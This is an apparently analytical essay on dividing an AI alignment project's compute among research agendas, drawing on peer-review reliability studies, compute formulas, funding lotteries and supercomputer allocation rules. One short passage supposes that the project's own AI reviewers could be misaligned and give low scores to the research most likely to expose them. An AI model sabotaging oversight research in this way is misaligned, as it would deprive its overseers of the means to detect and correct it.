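UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that an application had to pass all five criteria, so strength on innovation couldn't make up for a failure on actionability. This could hurt slow theoretical work, because an agent foundations researcher may struggle to name a tangible output. However, the fund said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and its winners included projects in mathematics, learning theory and economics.

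Applicants first sent a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution. UK AISI's research sponsors, experts assigned to proposals by subject, judged the outlines and helped the shortlisted applicants write full proposals. To avoid "advocacy bias", the rules kept sponsors off the panel that assessed the full proposals. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed them instead, and the rules left the funding decisions to a selection board.

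The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and supported 60 of those. Most applications were therefore rejected before the independent panel saw any, at a stage for which the timetable allowed one week. An agenda that the sponsors underrated would have been rejected then, and its supporters might never have learned why, because rejected applicants got no individual feedback.

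Companies paid for part of the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and said its money would not influence the selection and would only let the fund support more of the projects it had already vetted. That promise binds only OpenAI, and the fund's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so another company could favour an agenda without breaking them. OpenAI also made a good argument for minority agendas, that some research should be uncorrelated with the companies' own in case today's dominant methods stop working.

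Advisers can influence a fund too. UK AISI says its expert advisers guide the direction and research focus of the Alignment Project. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised it for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. Their preference might help a theoretical agenda, but different advisers could easily hurt one. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit and one of the 60 winners. The published selection rules give advisers no part in choosing projects, but a consolidated project would need to state what advisers may do when their own organisations apply.

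The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second competition was due to open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. The first round's rules are therefore the only ones available.

### How often reviewers agree

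The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how much its decisions depend on who does the reviewing. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the second experiment, which they ran in 2021. They picked a tenth of the submitted papers at random and sent each one to two separate committees that did not know about the duplication.

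The two committees disagreed on 203 (23 per cent) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In the first experiment, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 25.9 per cent of 166 papers.

A committee had marked some of these decisions as borderline, and when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for this, disagreement in 2021 fell to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. An applicant can't tell from one panel's unanimous rejection whether another panel would have unanimously accepted the same proposal.

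Beygelzimer and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the conference accepted fewer papers or more.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The top row covers papers that the committees chose for special presentations. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, and they agreed on only three, barely better than chance. The numbers are small, and the committees also considered which papers would interest a broad audience. Still, a project that gave its whole reserve to the few best-scoring proposals would probably be relying heavily on luck. Giving smaller shares to more proposals would make the outcome less arbitrary, as long as each share was large enough for a useful experiment.

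More recent data suggest the problem persists. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. Two committees simulated with its method, under conditions matched to NeurIPS 2021, disagreed about as often as the real ones had.

Grant reviewers face a harder task, because the research they are judging hasn't happened yet. Studies often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Researchers commonly call 0.75 good. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies that found correlations of 0.17 to 0.37 for a single reviewer, so a funder would need to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. In their own study of 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between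 2013 and 2024, the average correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.65.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement came from reviewers' stable tendencies, so replacing a few outlying reviewers would change little. Reviewers whom the funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to disagree less. The researchers suggest clearer criteria and more structured review forms, but expect only small improvements from either.

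A project could get steadier scores by using more reviewers. If one reviewer's reliability is r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

At the Austrian Science Fund, the correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same proposal (r) was 0.26. At that value, the average score has a reliability of 0.51 with three reviewers and 0.88 with 20. If all 20 evaluators in the illustration scored every proposal, a similar group would therefore produce much the same ranking. That consistency could be worse for a minority agenda than noise, because the average would repeat any error the reviewers share, while a noisy panel of three would occasionally let an unpopular proposal through.

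Reviewers agree much more often about weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of cases when it was one of the poorer ones, but in only 33 to 35 per cent when it was among the best. This may partly explain why Pier and colleagues found almost no agreement in a 2018 study that simulated NIH panels. All the applications they used had eventually won funding, so the reviewers had few clearly weak proposals to agree on.

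### Whether high scores predict good research

Disagreement between reviewers would matter less if the final scores still identified the best research. Li, who studied favouritism at the NIH, tested this with Leila Agha in 2015 using about 130,000 NIH-funded grants. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants that scored one standard deviation worse than the average funded grant had 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents.

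A later reanalysis, however, found that the scores had predictive power only in the top 2 per cent. Among grants in the best 20 per cent, they distinguished more productive projects from less productive ones with an accuracy of 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The NIH and similar agencies usually set their cut-off between the top 10 and 20 per cent, a range in which the scores barely distinguish better proposals from worse ones.

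Even reviewers' success at the very top may reflect applicants' fame, since famous scientists tend to get both good scores and citations, whatever the merits of a particular proposal. Nobody has a comparable set of old alignment proposals with known outcomes.

### Novelty and distance

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested whether reviewers' errors are random or count against unusual proposals more than others. They used a real grant competition at a US medical school, recruiting 142 researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigning each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

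Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point on a ten-point scale between the closest and the most distant evaluators. They think specialists notice more faults. Li, by contrast, found that NIH specialists favoured their own areas, but NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and argued about them in a meeting. Having reviewers work alone, without applicants' names, may remove the favouritism without making specialists less critical.

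Ranking the proposals by their closest experts' scores, instead of the average score from all their evaluators, changed a proposal's rank by about 32 places out of 150 on average. If a project sent interpretability proposals to interpretability specialists but agent foundations proposals to whoever was free, the two sets of scores would not be comparable. The mismatch might even help agent foundations, the minority agenda, because its reviewers would miss some of its faults.

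Scores rose with a little novelty but fell for the most novel fifth of proposals, an effect about as large as that of distance. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, so they compared proposals similar in subject, length and the author's publication record. They favour the explanation that experts misjudge ideas far from what they know, but they can't rule out that very novel research has worse prospects on average.

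Evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, so a project can't rely on split votes to identify new ideas that reviewers have misunderstood. Most reviewers may give such an idea the same mediocre score. Minority agendas also aren't always novel. Researchers have worked on agent foundations for many years, and some of the experts who reject it may understand it well.

### Reviewers for a merged project

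NeurIPS had more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021. A consolidated project would have far fewer outside reviewers, because it would have hired many of the best-qualified people. If it received 800 applications and wanted three reviews of each, 20 evaluators would have to write 120 reviews apiece. Stricter screening would reduce the work but give more power to the project's own staff.

Secrecy would make some agendas harder to review than others. Reviewers without clearance could read only a public version of each proposal. That might be enough for agent foundations, because a mathematician can check a proof without seeing an unreleased model, but not for interpretability research on such a model. The government could instead clear a standing group of reviewers, though the clearing agency could keep critics out of the group, just as it could keep them off a board.

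Review is also slow. UK AISI's *How to apply* planned for decisions eight to ten weeks after the 10 September 2025 deadline. The UK government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline, though some winners may have heard earlier. In that time, an AI agent like those in the Anthropic experiment could have completed about 80 consecutive 48-hour searches. The project's own research might overtake a plan before reviewers approved it. Peer review is therefore better suited to shares lasting several years than to a request for 5 more units next week.

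AI reviewers could work much faster. The organisers of AAAI, another AI conference, tried adding AI-written reviews without scores to the human ones for their 2026 meeting. But 20 copies of one model provide closer to one independent opinion than 20. The project's own models would also have an unusual conflict of interest, since a misaligned model could give low scores to the research most likely to expose it.

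### Review by fellow applicants

Astronomers have dealt with a shortage of reviewers by asking applicants to review each other's proposals. ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, has handled most of its proposals this way since 2021. Each team that submits a proposal names a reviewer, who ranks ten other proposals from best to worst and comments on each. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the observatory can reject the team's own proposal. Staff then combine the rankings into one list. The European Southern Observatory uses a similar method for its shorter observing requests.

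If applicants review each other's proposals, the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals, and no panel has to meet. In a consolidated project, applicants on the staff would also already have clearance. But the review would no longer be external, and the reviewers would depend on the project's leaders for their jobs.

Applicants also have a reason to rank strong rivals low. This matters less at ALMA, where ten proposals are a tiny part of the competition, than it would among 60 proposals, where ten would be a sixth. The project could remove most of the temptation by splitting the proposals into two groups, giving each group 50 units, and having each rank the other's proposals. It would also need to limit the number of proposals per team, since each one gives the team a reviewer's vote.

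None of this gives a minority agenda more sympathetic reviewers, because fellow applicants would reproduce the balance of opinion among the people who apply. Suppose again that three of 60 proposals come from agent foundations and 30 from interpretability, each from a different team, and that the project assigns ten reviewers to each proposal at random. An agent foundations proposal would get about five reviewers from interpretability, and there would be a 69 per cent chance that none of its reviewers worked on agent foundations.

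One version of the method would make this worse. In 2009, the astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed having applicants review each other's proposals and rewarding reviewers whose rankings came close to the consensus, so that nobody would gain by being careless or dishonest. A reviewer who saw merit in an unpopular agenda would then lower their own chance of getting compute by ranking it highly.

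### How much to leave to reviewers

External reviewers are harder for project leaders to capture than employees are, because they aren't trying to release a model and the leaders can't fire them. But leaders who write the call for proposals, run the screening and choose the reviewers could still get the result they want without changing any scores. Peer review also offers little protection against capture by a school of thought, because if most reviewers belong to one school, averaging their honest opinions is enough to let it win.

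Researchers are used to peer review and generally accept it, so they would see it as more legitimate than a decision by executives. They probably accept it partly because they can submit a rejected paper to the next conference. Beygelzimer and colleagues advise authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection, but researchers inside a single project would have nowhere else to apply. They might be much less forgiving if they learned that a second panel would have replaced half of the winners. The governments that supplied the chips might also want a better reason for the result than a difference of a tenth of a point in review scores.

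The evidence supports using expert reviewers to reject bad proposals much more than to choose among good ones. A project could ask reviewers only whether the work was competent and whether the experiment could teach anyone something, then divide the compute among the accepted proposals by another method, such as a lottery. This test would have to be narrower than the Alignment Project's five criteria, because a demand for tangible outputs could exclude good theory. A minority agenda would have a better chance under this test than in a ranking, where its proposals would have to be more popular than interpretability as well as sound.

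## Fixed formulas and lotteries

If experts can reject bad proposals but can't reliably rank good ones, a project could use a rule to allocate compute among the proposals that remain. Nobody has to vote on the result of a formula, so there is nobody to lobby once the project has adopted it. The project would need one formula to set the size of the reserve and another to divide it among agendas. Recent proposals for such formulas deal almost entirely with the size of the reserve.

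### A share tied to capability

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ptd (2026) asks AI companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more as models improve further. The index combines results from many tests of AI systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

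The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where by ptd's account safety often makes up at least 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. The 205 points seem to come from comparing Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion of damage, with the AI attack ptd considers the worst so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that caused $3–6 billion. If danger doubles with every five points, an assumption ptd calls heavily simplified, AI could cause Chernobyl-scale damage at between 203 and 208 points.

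The nuclear comparison is a weak basis for a research budget. A plant's safety budget pays for walls and pumps that engineers know how to build, but nobody knows how much research it will take to align a very capable system. The trigger also comes late, since on ptd's assumption danger would grow about 150-fold between Astra and 205 points. ptd concedes that the proposal is "obviously, not enough", but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent for stricter rules.

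A trigger of this kind also gives power to whoever measures the score. The leaders of a consolidated project could postpone the tests, or test only the models they release. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests private test questions and outside evaluators with access to internal models, which would make both harder.

### Minimum shares and maximum shares

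Lifland and Halstead's plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. One option in the plan would require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to running models for customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else, including making models more capable. The government would adjust the minimums as it measured new capabilities.

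Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the compute reserved for safety, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors, so auditors would not have to judge what counts as safety research.

This rule cleverly avoids the problem of definition, but it would work less well in a consolidated project. The project's competitors would be foreign, and its security officials would probably demand many exceptions, especially for interpretability research on unreleased models. The rule also wouldn't stop leaders from filling the 25 per cent with product work, since they could publish that safely.

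A later plan from the same group sets a maximum for capability research instead of a minimum for safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company before and after the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
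| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Of the 45 percentage points taken from capability research, customers get 32 and other research gets only 7. A project that adopted only the maximum could leave alignment research with 4 per cent, because limiting one use doesn't guarantee a minimum for another. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would add a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They think a year's delay is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

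Their definition of capability research is deliberately broad and includes any work that makes models more capable, even if the work also makes them safer. That would stop leaders from counting product development as alignment research, but it would also count some alignment post-training as capability research. A method that made a model both more honest and more useful would have to compete for compute with the training of the next model, while most agent foundations research would not.

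### Where the compute comes from

A formula that sets the size of the reserve also determines who gives something up. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides a growing supply of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator limits how much service customers can lose and how long the company can delay any new capability.

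If safety researchers get their extra compute from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If they get it from capability research, the capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare but makes customers wait longer for better models. It is better to take the compute from customers if they would gain more than a certain amount once development was finished, and from capability research if they would gain less.

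Gan also tested rules that fix safety's share in advance. Committing to a share before anyone knew how well safety research would work made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the research also advanced capabilities. This supports a fixed formula for most agendas, with post-training again the likely exception.

In the model's main case, safety research done at customers' expense and concentrated in the early years cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. When the chance started at 25 per cent, it fell to 14. In both cases, the accumulated risk roughly halved. These results depend on assumptions nobody can yet check about how quickly safety research reduces danger, so the advice to start early is more useful than the percentages.

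### Twenty per cent of what

OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team shows that a formula can leave a lot unspecified. The words "secured to date" in OpenAI's announcement set the base as the company's stock of compute in July 2023, though "secured" might include chips it had ordered but not received. They don't specify how much the team should get in any one of the four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would receive 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

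Suppose a project starts with 500 units of compute and triples its supply every year, to 1,500, 4,500 and 13,500 units. The table compares the units reserved for alignment research under each reading and under a promise of 20 per cent of each year's supply.

| Promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the starting stock each year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
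| 5% of the starting stock each year | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1% of the starting stock for three years, then 17% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.5% |
| 20% of current compute each year | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 20% |

If the promise is based on the starting stock, the reserve falls to 0.7 per cent of the project's compute after three years, even on the most generous reading. Under a promise based on current compute, researchers receive 40 times as much compute over the whole period as they would under either of the two least generous readings.

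Another disadvantage of the reading that leaves most of the compute until the end is that nobody could prove before the fourth year that OpenAI had broken its promise. OpenAI disbanded the team within the first year. Leaving the compute until late is also the opposite of the timing that Gan's model favours.

Reserving a percentage of current compute protects researchers when the project grows, but not if it loses chips, for instance because a member state withdraws. The charter could set the reserve at a fifth of current compute or last year's reserve, whichever is larger.

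### Counting the chips

The unit used to measure compute also matters. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job in chip-hours and convert the total into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a project promised a number of chips instead, its leaders could give alignment researchers the oldest ones. Leaders could also provide less computing power than promised by using a conversion rate that overvalued old chips.

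Counting idle chips towards the reserve is another loophole. In the example above, 7 per cent of the company's compute is idle because the chips are spares, under repair or not yet in service. In a project with 500 units, that would be 35 units. If the leaders counted all 35 towards a reserve of 100, researchers could use only 65.

Somebody therefore has to audit the figures. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In a fuller web version of the reallocation plan, under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) say serious attempts to cheat would defeat their basic method, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, the error is larger than the share that the company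 in their example uses for safety and other non-capability research before the reallocation. Auditors could expose a project that ignored its formula completely but might miss a reserve that was a few percentage points too small.

Dean and Larsen also suggest that companies report every two weeks on perhaps 30 research projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a consolidated project did this for its reserve, an agenda with 8 of the 100 units would appear two or three times per report on average. Over a year, outsiders could estimate how the project had divided the reserve without seeing a full list of its research.

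### Equal shares and the splitting problem

The simplest way to divide the reserve is to give every agenda the same amount. With five agendas, each gets 20 units, however unpopular it is. Few rules would be better for a minority agenda, as long as the list of agendas stays the same.

Suppose interpretability researchers then announce that they have two agendas. One group traces how a model computes its answers, and the other trains simple detectors to recognise dishonesty in the model's internal activity. There are now six agendas with 16.7 units each, and the two interpretability groups have 33.3 units between them. Nobody has changed the formula or started a new experiment. If an agenda divides into k parts while the other four stay whole, its share of the reserve is

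k / (k + 4)

so three parts would get 43 per cent and five would get 56. Once one agenda has done this, the others have to split too or lose compute.

Officials can also combine agendas. If they grouped agent foundations and interpretability as "understanding AI systems", there would be four agendas with 25 units each, and agent foundations researchers would have to bargain with the much larger interpretability group for part of one share.

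A charter could prevent splitting by freezing the list of agendas and making any offshoot share its parent's 20 units. But then a new agenda could never enter unless somebody had the power to decide that it was not an offshoot. That person would have the discretion that the formula was supposed to remove, and might attract less scrutiny than an executive who divides the compute openly, because a decision about categories looks administrative.

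### Shares by headcount or past results

Allocating compute in proportion to the number of researchers prevents a group from gaining compute by splitting, since its total headcount stays the same. But it also keeps small agendas small. If 100 researchers work on five agendas, in groups of 49, 25, 16, 9 and 1, the lone researcher gets 1% of the compute, which may be too little for any useful experiment.

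A compromise is to allocate compute in proportion to the square root of each group's size. The square roots are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20, so the shares are 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5 units. The lone researcher now gets five units. But if the largest group splits into two equal halves, its combined share rises from 35 units to 43. Any formula that consistently gives smaller groups more compute per person also rewards large groups for splitting.

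Allocating compute by headcount has other faults. Researchers tend to move to agendas that have chips, so this year's allocation affects next year's headcount. The project's leaders can also influence each agenda's share through hiring. And if AI agents counted as researchers, any team could increase its share by running more of them, at the $4 an hour each cost in the Anthropic experiment.

Shares of compute based on past results would reward success, but somebody would have to choose a measure, and researchers would adapt to it. In the 1990s, Australia based part of its university research funding on publication counts. In 2003 Linda Butler, who studied research policy, found that output had risen most in less-cited journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues later disputed that the quality of Australian research had suffered. Even with a good measure, an agenda that started with no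 compute would have no results and so get no compute the following year.

### Equal grants that researchers pass on

*From funding agencies to scientific agency* (Johan Bollen and colleagues, 2014) proposes a way to distribute funding without defining agendas. Every scientist would receive the same basic grant each year, and would have to pass on to other scientists a fixed fraction, such as half, of everything they received the year before, including what colleagues gave them. Scientists who impress many colleagues would end up with large budgets without anyone having to write grant proposals.

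Suppose 50 alignment researchers each get 2 of the reserve's 100 units and must pass on half of all they receive. Four of them work on agent foundations, and nobody else gives them anything. If the four give only to one another, the compute they pass on comes back to them and they keep their full 8 units, so a minority agenda can survive without persuading any outsiders.

But Bollen and colleagues would also have conflict-of-interest rules, which could stop people from giving to close collaborators. In a field of four people, everyone has probably worked with everyone else. If the four had to give half their compute to outsiders and still got nothing back, they would keep only 4 units. Researchers in an agenda of 30 would have far less trouble finding an eligible recipient among themselves.

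One advantage of the method for compute is that 20 researchers could pool their gifts to run an experiment on a frontier model, which may need far more than 2 units. It would be harder to stop two researchers from privately agreeing to give to each other regardless of what they think of each other's work. Somebody would still have to decide who counts as an alignment researcher.

### How supercomputer centres divide their time

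Public supercomputer centres have long divided computing time by formula. The US Department of Energy runs large machines for outside scientists at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. In recent years it has assigned about 60 per cent of the time to INCITE, a competition open to researchers from any institution and decided mainly by peer review. Another 20 per cent has gone to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, which favours the department's own priorities, and the directors of the computing centres have allocated the other 20 per cent.

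At the department's other large centre, NERSC in California, departmental research programmes such as fusion and nuclear physics have allocated 80 per cent of the compute among projects that serve their missions. The leadership challenge has received 10 per cent, and the director has kept 10 per cent in reserve.

These formulas divide time among decision-makers, who then choose the research. A consolidated project could do the same by giving 60 of its 100 units to external reviewers, 20 to project leaders and 20 to a research director. This would avoid the splitting problem, because interpretability researchers would gain nothing by calling themselves two agendas. A researcher whom the reviewers rejected could still apply to the director. But agent foundations would have no guaranteed share, and all three allocators might turn it down.

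Argonne and Oak Ridge can also take back part of an allocation from a team that has used little of it by the middle of the year. That keeps expensive machines busy, but in an alignment reserve the same rule would penalise researchers who needed months of theory before their first large experiment. They would need the right to save unused compute for later.

The main formula in Europe divides computing time according to financial contributions. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with the European Union and participating countries, gives the Union a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid, which can reach half on the largest machines. The countries that paid for the rest divide the remaining time. At LUMI in Finland, for example, EuroHPC gets half the time and the countries in the LUMI consortium share the other half according to their contributions.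 This resembles geographic return at the European Space Agency, except that countries receive computing time instead of contracts. A country can then use its own share to support an agenda that the others reject.

EuroHPC divides the Union's time further by type of use. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) describes rules from December 2023 that allowed up to 20 per cent for AI and data-intensive work on machines with AI chips, up to 50 per cent for extremely large projects and up to 70 per cent for regular ones. These figures add up to more than 100 because they are maximums. High demand from other users could also reduce the AI allocation. A minority agenda needs a guaranteed minimum, because it could be entitled to "up to 20 units" and still get none.

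Bas and Acelas also recommended lowering the minimum size of AI projects so that more researchers working on trustworthy AI could use the machines. An alignment reserve should probably have a low minimum too. If no project could ask for fewer than 10 units, researchers who needed 3 would have to exaggerate their needs or not apply.

### Drawing lots above a quality bar

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject proposals that fall below a standard, and the funder draws the winners at random from some or all of the rest. Shahar Avin, a philosopher of science, has made one of the most developed arguments for partial lotteries. In *Centralized Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, he simulated scientists searching a landscape in which each location is a possible research project and its height is the project's scientific value. A central funder decided which projects went ahead, and a location's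 value could change as scientists explored it.

Choosing the projects that looked best to the existing scientists worked well enough on small landscapes, but methods that included random choice did significantly better on large ones. Scientists can judge projects near their own more easily than distant ones, so a funder who relies on their judgement tends to fund familiar work. A lottery also funds some projects further from what those scientists know.

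The result depends on how Avin represents what reviewers can see, and nobody knows whether alignment research is a large landscape in his sense. The AI agents in the Anthropic experiment narrowed their search much as he would expect, but this apparently did little harm to their scores. That is some evidence against sacrificing much for variety, at least within post-training.

The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots mainly to break ties. It tested the method on fellowships for young researchers before extending it to all its grants in 2021. Statisticians there developed a model that estimates how uncertain each proposal's rank is, given the reviewers' scores. The foundation funds proposals that are clearly above the cut-off and rejects those clearly below, while proposals whose likely range of ranks includes the cut-off can enter the draw.

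Few proposals reach the draw under this system. In a study of 134 fellowship applications, the foundation's usual procedure sent eight to the lottery. A procedure with no panel meeting would have sent 19 or 23, depending on the number of reviewers, and would have cost about half as much to run. The lottery therefore protects Swiss applicants near the funding cutoff from arbitrary decisions, but it does little for a minority agenda, whose proposals would get low scores from most reviewers and never reach the draw.

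The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, went further in 2022, when it began a trial lottery for its small research grants, worth up to £10,000 each. Assessors decide only whether an application is good enough to fund, and every application that passes has the same chance of being drawn. The academy reported that it then received more applications and made awards to a wider range of universities and to more researchers from ethnic minorities. It compared the results with earlier years, so other causes may have contributed. The academy also risks little money on each draw, whereas one experiment on a frontier model could use a large part of the compute reserved for alignment.

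Even a lottery among all sound proposals doesn't guarantee a small agenda any awards. If 20 of 60 equally good proposals win, the three from agent foundations have a 29 per cent chance of getting nothing, the same as under fair peer review. But if biased reviewers would have ranked all three near the bottom for being unfashionable, a lottery raises the agenda's chance of at least one award from almost nothing to 71 per cent, as long as all three proposals pass the quality bar.

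The project would also have to limit the number of tickets, or a team could use AI agents to fill the draw with entries. One ticket per researcher would prevent that but would again favor larger teams. The project could instead hold a separate draw for each agenda, but it would then have to define the agendas again.

### Capture, legitimacy and expertise

The main advantage of a formula over project leadership is that pressure from a release deadline can't change its result. Anyone who wants to influence the result has to do it while the project is writing the rule, or later by reinterpreting its terms. Supporters of today's leading agendas would be well placed to do both, since they would probably supply most of the drafters. The rule would also give researchers little protection if leaders could amend it quickly, so a charter could make every change wait a year before taking effect.

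An official who runs a lottery in secret can repeat the draw until the agenda they favor wins. To prevent this, the project could number the proposals and commit in advance to choosing winners with random numbers that a public body will publish on a set day. Anyone with access to the numbered list could then check the results. Even a classified project could let cleared representatives of the losing agendas check them.

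People seem willing to accept a lottery for some research but not for everything. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer Grants, which fund unusual ideas. In a survey of applicants that Mengyao Liu and colleagues published in 2020, 63 per cent of the 126 respondents supported the lottery for these grants and 25 per cent opposed it. For other kinds of grant, 40 per cent supported a lottery and 37 per cent opposed it. Previous winners were more favourable than losers. The governments paying for an AI project might be harder to convince, particularly if they believed a model's safety depended on the result of a lottery.

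Formulas use very little expertise. Equal shares give a failing agenda the same 20 units every year as one that is about to succeed. Formulas also respond slowly. Under equal shares, Oppenheimer would have had to keep funding the plutonium gun after it failed, until somebody changed the rule.

A director's reserve, like those at the supercomputer centres, would reduce this problem. If the formula split 80 of the 100 units equally among five agendas and left 20 for a director to assign, each agenda would still get at least 16 units. The director could double an agenda's compute within days of a promising experiment, and a mistake would waste at most 20 units.

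## When an agenda that most experts doubt still merits compute

Agent foundations would get 20 of the 100 units under equal shares, even if every evaluator expected it to fail, but might get none under a strict ranking. The ranking shows which agenda is most likely to work, but to divide the compute, an allocator also needs to know how much each agenda would gain from one more unit. An evaluator who ranks agent foundations last can still reasonably want it to have some of the reserve, because the favourite may already have more compute than it can use well.

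### The chemists who all chose the better method

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, a paper in the philosophy of science, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so everyone uses them. They never find the structure, because only model building could have revealed it. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had built models.

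Scientists can believe one theory and work on another. Kitcher argues that a scientist who only wants to find the truth for herself has little reason to develop an idea she thinks is false. Doing so makes sense only if she belongs to a group that gains when somebody tries the less likely option. An allocator already decides for a group, so supporters of a minority agenda don't have to convince the evaluators that it will probably work.

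Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force was strong enough to move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory, and Kitcher thinks this benefited geology, even if they were unreasonable given the evidence at the time. He judges Joseph Priestley almost as favorably for defending the mistaken phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up.

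### Dividing 100 units between two agendas

An illustration with invented numbers shows how large a minority agenda's share should be. Experts believe that at most one of two agendas can work. They give the mainstream agenda an 80 per cent chance of being the one that works and the minority agenda 10 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for neither. If an agenda is workable and gets x units, it succeeds with probability

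1 − exp(−x/c)

where c measures how much compute the research needs. With c units, a workable agenda has a 63 per cent chance of success. With twice as much it has 86 per cent, and with three times as much 95 per cent, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

If the minority agenda gets x of the 100 units, the project's overall chance of success is

0.8 × (1 − exp(−(100 − x)/c)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−x/c))

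A little more compute for the mainstream agenda raises this at a rate of (0.8/c) × exp(−(100 − x)/c) per unit. For the minority agenda the rate is (0.1/c) × exp(−x/c). If one rate is higher, the project gains by moving compute to that agenda, so at the best split the two are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

ln 8 = (100 − 2x)/c

x = 50 − (c/2) × ln 8

The 8 is the ratio of the experts' odds, 80 to 10, and its logarithm is about 2.08. At c = 20, x is about 29 and the chance of success is 85 per cent, compared with 79 per cent if the mainstream agenda gets everything. The hundredth unit would have added only about 0.03 percentage points if it had gone to the mainstream agenda, whereas the first unit given to the minority agenda adds about half a point.

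As c rises, x falls, and it reaches zero when c is 100/ln 8, or about 48. If research needs more compute than that, even the last unit of compute is more useful in the mainstream agenda than the first unit would be in the minority agenda. The formula is Kitcher's, with units of compute in place of scientists.

| c | Best share for the minority agenda | Chance of success with no share | Chance of success with the best share |
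|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 units | 80.0% | 89.6% |
| 20 | 29 units | 79.5% | 85.4% |
| 30 | 19 units | 77.1% | 79.3% |
| 40 | 8 units | 73.4% | 73.8% |
| 50 | none | 69.2% | 69.2% |

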